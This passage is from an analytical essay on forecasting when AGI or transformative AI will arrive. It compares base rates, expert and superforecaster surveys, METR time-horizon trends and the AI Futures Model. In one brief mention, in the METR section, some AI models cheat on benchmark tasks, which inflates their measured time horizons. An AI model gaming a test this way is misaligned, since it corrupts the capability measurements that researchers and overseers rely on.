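The last column gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research, which makes little sense. The column beside it weights earlier years by how much technological progress they contained, so everything before 1956 adds up to only 139 modern years. With that adjustment, the starting date matters a great deal for Laplace's rule but very little for a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 or lower.

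The first-trial probability remains the largest source of disagreement. Davidson favoured values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and in the 1956 column the results for those two values differ by a factor of almost six. Nobody has shown that the method forecasts well. Davidson wanted to test it on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left this for future work.

### Is the model too simple?

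Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a visual guide to the report, explains that the model treats each calendar year as a separate attempt with the same chance of success. But research builds on earlier results, and nobody could have produced AGI in 1957. A commenter on the guide's version on the forum LessWrong, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, argues that there is no clear-cut "first trial" that anyone could sensibly assign a probability to, and considers the whole method useless.

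Davidson's reply to the first problem is fairly strong. He built versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, such as human-level vision and human-level planning, and kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring more achievements makes success less likely in the early years and more likely later, so after several decades the unrealistic start makes little difference.

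These versions assume that the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing, and knowing this could change the answer substantially. If three independent achievements were missing in 2020, and each had Laplace's 20% chance of arriving by 2036, the chance of getting all three by then would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But a forecaster can only learn what is missing by looking at AI systems, which the method deliberately avoids.

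The commenter also points out that the first-trial probability describes how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it, but people have to judge this today, knowing how the research went. This objection is harder to answer. Davidson chose his values by asking what chance of success in the first fifty or hundred years seemed reasonable. That question is easier to think about, but answering it still takes judgement.

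### What a base rate can support in 2026

The most serious objection is that the method ignores visible progress. The person in isolation would treat 2026 like 1986, as one more year without AGI, however much AI had improved in between. Davidson accepted this and offered his figures only as a starting point. In 2021 he thought the evidence he had left out pointed in both directions. AI systems were not close to running a company or doing scientific research, which made AGI less likely in the next few years, but surveys of experts gave higher probabilities than his model did.

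The lower a forecaster's starting probability, the stronger the evidence needed to reach a given forecast. A 5% chance of AGI in the next twenty years means odds of 19 to 1 against. To get from there to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 19 times as likely to appear if AGI is coming within that time as if it is not. From Laplace's 22%, evidence about three and a half times as likely would be enough. Two people could therefore agree about what recent AI progress means and still give very different forecasts because they started from different probabilities.

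In 2026 a base rate should influence the final estimate much less than direct evidence about AI systems and how fast they are improving. Davidson wrote that the more readers trust such evidence, the less they should rely on his results. The base rate is still useful for judging very low forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% for 2043 is below even the 1% at the bottom of Davidson's range for 2036, so it has to depend on specific reasons, such as their requirement that AI be deployed at scale. A forecast of 40% or 60% can be reasonable despite being far above the base rate, but the forecaster should be able to say what evidence accounts for the difference.

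The starting estimate should exclude any evidence the forecaster plans to add later. Davidson's 15% for 2036 already includes the rapid growth of compute that he expected, so a forecaster who starts there and then raises the figure because compute is growing quickly counts the same evidence twice. Someone who plans to use compute trends later should start from the version of his estimate that counts only calendar years.

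## Asking experts and forecasters

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people who know a subject. It lets forecasters include what people have learned from AI systems, which a base rate leaves out. The organisers choose a panel, word the questions and combine the answers into one forecast, and these choices can move the result by many years.

### Choosing the panel

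Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals to take part in their 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critical article, called it the biggest poll of its kind up to then. Inviting people based on their publications stops organisers from picking those whose views they like. But researchers can ignore the invitation, and Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may still include too many people who are optimistic about the field.

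Müller and Bostrom's older survey shows how much the choice of group can affect the answer. They asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of HLMI. The median answer was 90% among people from a conference on AGI, but 50% among respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors. People who go to a conference on AGI have usually already decided that the subject is worth studying. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* makes a similar point about leaders of organisations working on AI risk, who are more worried about AI than other experts and probably also expect AGI sooner.

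Organisers can instead choose people for their forecasting record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts someone as a superforecaster if they were among the most accurate 2% in a year of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, or did very well on a public forecasting site. The tournament and the site mostly covered geopolitics, so superforecasters have good records on questions unlike this one. AI researchers know the subject but usually have no forecasting record.

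### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Researchers can ask people how likely an event is by a given year, or by what year it reaches a given probability. Someone with a complete and consistent forecast would give matching answers to both questions. Grace and colleagues tested this by giving the two versions to different respondents. The combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years when the question fixed the year, but after only 17 years when it fixed the probability.

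If the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving is constant, reaching a 50% chance in 34 years implies about a 33% chance within twenty years, and reaching it in 17 years implies about 56%. So the form of the question can change the forecast by 23 percentage points, more than twice the effect of a fairly severe political shock such as a five-year halt in AI development, which would lower a 60% forecast to 50%.

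The gap may exist because each version gives people a different number to start from. A respondent who sees "ten years" can write 1%, while one who has to name the year for a 10% chance may pick a fairly near year, because 10% doesn't sound like much. Grace and colleagues couldn't tell which version better reflected what people believed, so they combined the two. Their date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

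An organiser could ask the same people both versions of the question, show them where their answers conflict and ask them to decide between them. This takes more of each person's time, which is hard to get from thousands of busy researchers but possible with a small panel.

### Fitting a curve to each person's answers

Either version produces only a few points for each respondent, and the organisers need a probability for every year. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within ten years, 50% within thirty and 90% within seventy. One curve from the family passes very close to all three points:

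*F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/17.9) × e^(−*t*/17.9)

Here *t* is the number of years from now and *F*(*t*) is the chance that HLMI has arrived by then. At twenty years the formula gives about 31%. The respondent never stated that number, and a different family of curves would give a slightly different one.

Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so the method can't represent someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive. This has little effect on a twenty-year forecast, where the curve lies between points the respondent chose, but it matters more for dates late in the century.

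### Taking the mean or the median

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10%, 30% and 80%. The mean is 40% and the median is 30%. If the highest forecast rises from 80% to 95%, the mean rises to 45% and the median stays at 30%. Using the median limits the effect of a few extreme or careless answers, but it also limits the effect of a forecaster who has a good reason for an extreme view.

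A third method averages the odds instead of the probabilities. The three forecasts correspond to odds of 0.11, 0.43 and 4. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives odds of 0.58, or a probability of about 37%. This method gives more weight than the mean to forecasts very close to 0% or 100%, so a single answer of 0.01% can lower the result considerably.

The main surveys combine their answers differently. Grace and colleagues average everyone's curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. Murphy and colleagues usually report the median of the panel's answers, but they use averages when people divide 100% among several outcomes, because the averages always add up to 100% and the medians might not.

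A single figure doesn't show how much people disagree. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 survey, therefore recommends showing the range covered by the middle half of respondents' curves. Murphy and colleagues calculated that 51% of the total variation in answers to their own panel's questions came from disagreement between people, and 49% from the uncertainty each person expressed about their own forecast. For example, a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than a tenth. A larger panel would measure this disagreement more precisely but wouldn't eliminate it.

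The reanalysis also recommends pooling answers to the survey's questions about tasks and occupations. Earlier summaries used only the tasks question, which gave a date of 2047. Pooling makes some sense if both questions describe the same machines. But only the tasks question included an instruction to assume no major disruption, so the pooled forecast neither excludes disruption nor fully accounts for it.

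### Discussion and the 2022 persuasion tournament

Unlike people who answer a survey alone, participants in a Delphi survey can learn from each other. They answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others wrote. Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* proposes such a survey and notes that the rounds may produce a consensus on some questions and a clearer division of opinion on others. Discussion can correct factual mistakes, but it can also lead people to copy a confident colleague, and then their errors no longer cancel out when the organisers average the answers.

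The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more competitive form of discussion in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part from June to October 2022, and the tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Participants worked in teams and wrote down the reasons for their forecasts.

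The organisers could not wait until 2060 to score forecasts about that year, so they used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions. This method rewards a forecaster for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. If those forecasters are careful, the best way to predict their answers should be to make a careful estimate oneself. However, a participant who knows something the others don't gains nothing by using it.

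*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the dates they gave for "advanced AI":

| Group | People who answered | Median year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| Experts in the subject | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

The experts' and forecasters' medians were still fourteen years apart after four months in which each group had a reason to persuade the other. But their intervals mostly overlap, and nine subject experts are too few to represent their profession. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these forecasts are useful mainly for comparison with later ones.

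### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people every month to track how their views change and eventually check their accuracy. It began in June 2025 and will run until 2028. The 339 experts at its launch were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

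The experts' median date for AGI was 2050 in the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work, using professionals' performance in 2025 as the baseline.

A footnote to the results describes the milestone differently, as AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so the definition is inconsistent.

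Superforecasters, like the experts, thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, their median date was 2047, and the median expert gave a 25% chance to 2039 or earlier and 75% to 2065 or earlier.

With the 80% included, the experts' overall chance is about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. A straight line between those points implies a twenty-year forecast of roughly **33% by the end of 2046**. This forecast is approximate because the expert with the median date may not be the one with the median probability.

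Because the definition requires AGI to be commercially available, the forecast depends partly on politics. If a government kept the first such system secret, or banned its sale, the technology would exist but wouldn't count as AGI. A company can have the same effect by holding a model back, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model in 2026. The institute also asked panellists in this wave which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary doesn't include the results. The summary therefore doesn't show how much of the delay they attributed to regulation, war or a shortage of chips.

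Another question in the same wave comes closer to transformative AI. It used the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by how broadly they affect society. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture or the printing press, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10, for a combined **35% chance of an effect on roughly the scale of the agricultural revolution by 2040**. Superforecasters gave a combined 31.5%.

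These figures are well above the 20% or so that the AGI answers imply for about the same date. Part of the gap may arise because one question uses averages and the other medians, since a few very high answers raise an average. Many historians also consider the printing press less transformative than the industrial revolution, and AI might change society as much as the printing press did without being able to do every office job. The scale measures AI's actual effect on society, so panellists had good reason to allow for regulation and slow adoption.

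### The dispute over the three scenarios

In LEAP's first wave, experts estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, raised two objections.

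The post argued that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists had no option for less progress, which may have biased their answers toward faster progress. A member of the institute's team replied that panellists were choosing the scenario that matched best, so the slow one also covered anything slower. Some panellists had said that the slow scenario had already happened. The software part of the objection is weaker now, because by May 2026 a model could complete software tasks that take an expert about three hours with 80% success, on a benchmark from the testing organisation METR.

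The other objection was that the answers were predicted vote shares rather than probabilities. Respondents were asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. If a candidate is forecast to get 55% of the vote, that doesn't mean they have a 55% chance of winning.

A panellist might be certain that opinion in 2030 will be divided, with 23% choosing "rapid". Another might see a 30% chance of a world where 70% of the panel chooses "rapid", and a 70% chance of a world where only 3% does. The expected share is then

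0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.23

Both would answer 23%, although they have very different views about what is going to happen.

The team member at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. He argued that asking people to predict the panel's later judgement makes it possible to reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. After further criticism, the institute corrected the report's "23% chance", a figure the panel never gave. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, has the same correction.

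The 2026 question about AGI also depends on the panel's later opinion, but it doesn't have this problem because panellists gave the probability of a definite event, namely that more than half of them would agree.

### Comparing the groups

LEAP's first three waves gave little evidence that economists are more sceptical than computer scientists, or that people in the AI industry are the most optimistic. The institute compared pairs of expert groups 408 times and found 32 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. However, people within each group disagreed so much that modest differences would be hard to detect with groups of this size. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the result is weak evidence about the staff of those companies.

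The leaders of those companies do expect AGI sooner. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years. Executives see their companies' unreleased models, which most panellists don't, but they also have a product to sell and money to raise. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they were only slightly too optimistic about recent progress, while superforecasters had underestimated it the most.

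Superforecasters have moved towards the experts. In the 2022 tournament their median date was fourteen years later than the experts' date, and in spring 2026 it was three years earlier. The two dates used different definitions, so the change is only approximate. But LEAP repeated its Richter scale question after nine months, and superforecasters raised their expected level by about twice as much as experts did. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* still found that when the two groups disagreed, experts usually predicted more progress.

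Crowds on open forecasting sites tend to give much earlier dates. Anyone can join Metaculus and change their forecasts at any time. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* counts nearly 2,000 responses to the Metaculus question about general AI and notes that the site has done well on near-term political and economic events. The crowd's date was July 2033 in early 2026, according to the newsletter *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), and had moved to April 2030 by December.

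That is about twenty years earlier than the LEAP experts' date, but much of the gap may come from the questions and their timing rather than from optimism. The Metaculus question requires an AI to pass only four set tests, while LEAP's requires strong performance in every office occupation. The Metaculus forecast also includes seven months of news since LEAP's spring wave. But people who forecast AGI in their spare time are probably more interested in it than most, and may expect it sooner for the same reason that people at an AGI conference do. A fair comparison would ask both groups the same question in the same week.

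### Who knows about politics

AI researchers have no special knowledge of whether China will blockade Taiwan, and most diplomats can't say how long AI development would take to recover from a blockade. Surveys of foreign policy specialists cover some of what the AI surveys leave out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026) reports what such specialists expect of advanced AI and its governance in 2035. They disagreed about nearly everything except that governments are failing to keep up. For the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, nearly 450 strategists and specialists in long-range planning answered questions in late 2025 about the world in ten years. The futures they pointed to include a war over Taiwan and AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. These respondents know a lot about war, but their views on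 AI deserve less weight than those of people who build or test it.

LEAP comes closest to combining the two kinds of knowledge. Its members include AI scientists, policy specialists and superforecasters with good records on geopolitics, and they answer questions about all of these subjects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because both models were already public. The forecast therefore covers only one narrow kind of restriction, and the chance of any significant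 government restriction must be higher.

Most of the conditional forecasts in the same wave were about how AI will affect politics and society. For instance, experts gave about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Someone estimating when transformative AI will arrive needs forecasts of how politics and war would affect AI, such as the chance of AGI by 2046 with and without a war that stops chip production in Taiwan. LEAP could ask the same people for both forecasts and the probability of the war, then compare the answers of its policy specialists with those of its computer scientists.

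AI systems could answer such questions too. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general models are only about six months behind. One system can draw on both military history and the details of chip manufacturing, and can answer hundreds of versions of a question for less than a human panel costs. But Alexander says conditional forecasts still need testing. They are also hard to score, because if the war never happens, nobody learns how it would have affected AI development.

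## Extrapolating technical trends

Experts who give a date for AGI rarely show how they reached it. A trend model calculates the date from explicit estimates of how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving and how capable it has to become. Anyone who disagrees with an estimate, including one that depends on politics, can replace it and see how much the date changes.

### Biological anchors

The earliest models of this kind compared computers with the brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each used the brain's operations per second to predict, around 2000, that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and when a developer would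 be able to afford that much. The comparison with the brain is called the "biological anchor".

The forecast date is the year when a developer can first afford enough compute to train transformative AI. As an invented example, suppose that training it with 2020's methods takes a billion times as much compute as a developer could afford in 2020, a gap of about thirty doublings. If cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms together close the gap by one doubling a year, the forecast date is 2050, but if they close it by one doubling every eight months, the date is 2040.

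Cotra's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was 2050. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than she and others had assumed, and Sarma and colleagues report that models like hers, updated with newer trends, give central estimates of around 2030. But the amount of compute required is still a guess, because nobody knows how closely training an AI resembles what a brain does.

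### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

A newer approach replaces the brain with a benchmark. METR gives AI systems tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve for the chance that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵏ)

*H* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI can work on its own. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

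METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time of the horizon at 196 days, or about seven months, for the whole period since 2019, and at 131 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023. If the doubling time *d* stays constant, the wait for any target is

*d* × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

By May 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was about three hours. A common target is the automated coder, an AI that can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the 80% horizon needed for this at one year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 667 times three hours, or 9.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, reaching the target takes a little over three years. If each takes seven months, it takes about five and a half. The table gives the resulting dates for this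 target and three others.

| 80% horizon required | Doublings from three hours | Date if doublings take 4 months | Date if doublings take 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 5.8 | April 2028 | October 2029 |
| 1 working year | 9.4 | July 2029 | November 2031 |
| 3 working years | 11.0 | January 2030 | October 2032 |
| 100 working years | 16.0 | September 2031 | September 2035 |

For the one-year target, the choice of doubling time moves the date by 28 months. The choice of target matters even more. Kokotajlo used a three-year target until early 2026, when a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him, and he has wondered whether the right target might be one month or 100 years. But all eight dates fall well before 2046, so the choice matters much more for a forecast about 2030 than for one about the next twenty years.

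A forecaster also has to use the same success rate for the starting point and the target. METR's best-known time horizons are for 50% success, and in May 2026 its tasks could reliably measure them up to about 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours but keeping a target that Kokotajlo set for 80% success would make the forecast date 10 to 17 months too early.

The current horizon is itself uncertain. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings. METR has few long tasks, and had timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. Some models also cheat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270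 hours if it counted cheating as success. At four months per doubling, that difference equals a year and a half of progress.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a subtler problem by re-analysing METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty minutes. An AI can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could make past growth a poor guide to future growth. However, METR's estimates rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. The horizon doubled every 3.7 months over that period, entirely above the range where horizons grow more easily.

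### How the AI Futures Model works

Extending the horizon trend by date assumes that whatever has driven it will continue unchanged. The AI Futures Project's model does not make this assumption, because growth in compute and staff may slow, AI may speed up AI research, and the horizon may grow faster than exponentially.

The third reason follows from the definition. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and a trend with a constant doubling time never gets there. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (an invented figure), the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

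*d* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10*d*

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. It passes one working year in June 2028, about a year earlier than if the doubling time stayed constant. The data barely constrain how quickly the doubling time shrinks. Thomas Kwa points out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

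The model's central quantity is effective compute, which combines hardware with better methods:

*E* = *C* × *S*

*C* is the compute used to train the best AI, and *S* measures software efficiency. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with half the compute, *S* doubles. For early 2026, Kwa estimates that *C* grows 2.6-fold a year and *S* fivefold, so *E* grows 13-fold.

The modellers then use the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. If *E* grows 13-fold a year while the horizon doubles every four months, each doubling requires about a 2.4-fold increase in *E*. The 9.4 doublings to a one-year horizon therefore require about 3,000 times as much effective compute as in May 2026. The model projects *C* and *S* forward to find the date when their product reaches that level. If compute grows more slowly, the requirement stays the same but the date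 is later. Kokotajlo and colleagues run the calculation many times with different parameter values to produce a range of dates.

An automated coder can write the code for an experiment almost at once, but human researchers are still needed to decide which experiments to run with the company's limited compute. The model represents "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from results, separately from coding. An AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher when its research taste matches that of the best human researcher.

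Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the feedback from AI-assisted research as a loop in which more capable AI adds to total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. Each link can be weak. Extra workers achieve little if they are waiting for compute, and good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the median run of the December 2025 model, once AI does all the research, better research taste alone isn't enough to keep progress accelerating, since each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of runs, each doubling takes less time than the last.

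One of the main disagreements about the model is how strong this loop is. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Davidson became more confident in the loop after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), since progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed without running short of compute, though he still thinks a compute shortage could limit the loop later. Even if Naam is right, a forecast of transformative AI within twenty years could still hold. Kwa's simpler model leaves out research taste and rules out runaway growth, yet its median date for AI automating 99% of AI research is 2032.

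### Coding speed-up and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives two reasons for not relying on the time horizon alone. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend is faster than exponential.

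The authors' preferred anchor is now coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

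and gives **May 2028**. The target matters much less than it does for the time horizon. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, delays the date by less than four months.

The weak point is the estimate of current uplift. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, but they may well have overestimated it. With the same growth rate and target, starting from 1.2 gives May 2029 and starting from 4 gives September 2027. This twenty-month spread is smaller than the one from different doubling times in the horizon forecast.

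The other new anchor is revenue. The crudest method extends AI revenue until it rivals the whole economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculated in December 2025 that revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The August version instead relates the leading AI company's revenue to the capability of its models, and includes a guess at how much that company would be earning when the automated coder arrives. Because of this link, slower growth in data centres also slows the forecast growth in revenue. But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company uses to serve customers rather than to train new models.

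All three anchors gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same people chose the parameters for each anchor and the full model uses the same projections of compute and staff for all three. If a war made those projections wrong, all three dates would be wrong.

### Political assumptions inside the inputs

Kokotajlo and colleagues note that chip production, investment, recruitment and energy could each limit growth. Projecting any of these seemingly technical or commercial inputs requires assumptions about what governments will do.

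| Input | What it affects in the model | What steady growth assumes about politics |
|---|---|---|
| Chip output | Compute for training and experiments | Factories in Taiwan keep running, and export rules don't become much stricter |
| Investment | Compute and the number of researchers | Lenders and shareholders don't pull out because of a war, a financial crisis or new rules |
| Electricity | The share of chips that developers can use | Authorities approve power stations, grid connections and data centres fast enough |
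| Movement of researchers | Human research effort | Visa and security rules let companies keep hiring from abroad |
| Permission to train | Whether developers can turn compute and ideas into a new model | No law, treaty or order forbids or delays the largest training runs |

Permission to train is the easiest of the five inputs to overlook because forecasting models usually have no number for it. In these models, a developer trains a better AI as soon as it has the means. The other four inputs are at least part of the projections of compute and staff, which a forecaster can lower. Kwa, for example, assumes that the number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, but he gives no separate figure for immigration policy.

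Extrapolating the time horizon by date leaves all five assumptions unstated. The data come from years in which no war cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan and no government stopped the largest training runs, so the forecast depends on more years like those. The revenue anchor adds another assumption, since a ban on selling a powerful model would reduce its developer's revenue without making the model less capable.

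### How a cut in compute growth delays the date

Kwa's model has only eight parameters, which makes it possible to follow a cut in compute from start to finish. The yearly growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to

(*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ / *S*^β

*L* is the number of human researchers and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. When *f* is 75%, researchers can concentrate on the remaining quarter, so each of those tasks gets four times as many people. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how much harder progress becomes as software improves. The automated share *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

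With a value from the middle of each of Kwa's ranges, AI automates 99% of AI research around the start of 2033. Now suppose that a trade restriction cuts the growth of compute from 2.6-fold to 1.3-fold a year during 2027 and 2028, and that compute then returns to its previous growth rate. The effects follow in order:

1. By January 2029, developers have a quarter of the compute they would otherwise have had.
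2. They have run fewer experiments, so their software is less than half as efficient as it would have been.
3. Effective compute is therefore only about a ninth as large.
4. AI has automated 78% of research tasks instead of 89%, so each remaining task gets about half as many people.
5. Developers never make up the lost compute, so experiments stay scarce and the gap in software keeps widening for some time after growth recovers.

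In this scenario, AI automates 99% of AI research around the start of 2035, two years later than before. Part of the delay comes directly from having fewer chips to train on, and the rest comes from slower research. A forecaster who counted only the chips that developers failed to buy would miss the effect of slower research.

The size of the delay depends on how well extra labour can replace compute. Kwa assumes that extra labour can always replace some compute. In the AI Futures Model, labour is a slightly poorer substitute, so a shortage of compute would slow progress more as AI workers became plentiful. When Kokotajlo and colleagues lowered their projections of compute and staff in December 2025, their date for a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the automated coder, became about a year later.

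The effect of a two-year delay depends on the forecast's deadline. It would push an arrival date of 2033 past a 2034 deadline but leave it well before a 2046 one. A disruption would change a twenty-year forecast much only if it lasted a long time or happened when progress was already slow.

### From software to other work

An automated coder is not transformative AI, and good results on METR's tasks may not carry over to most jobs. METR notes that its tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can check, while ordinary work involves other people and often has no agreed measure of success. It also notes that the people it times are new to each task, so an eight-hour task may take much less time for an employee who already knows the project.

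METR's latest tests support this objection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evaluations of skills that matter for AI research, including some that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These skills are close to what the AI Futures Model calls research taste.

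Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The task lengths estimated from METR's benchmark at 80% success were 33 times those reported inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work improved as fast as the benchmark, it would lag by 20 months with four-month doublings, or about three years with seven-month doublings. That would barely affect a twenty-year forecast. But Naam also found that task lengths inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If this continues, the lag will keep growing. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend, but it deserves more weight than another benchmark would because it comes from real work.

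The modellers reply that AI doesn't have to learn every job directly from today's methods. Kokotajlo argues that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the breakthroughs needed for other work will follow sooner. This is plausible for office work that developers can simulate on a computer, but less convincing for work where each attempt takes months or the results are hard to judge. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their own conversion from AI research skills to general abilities is very rough.

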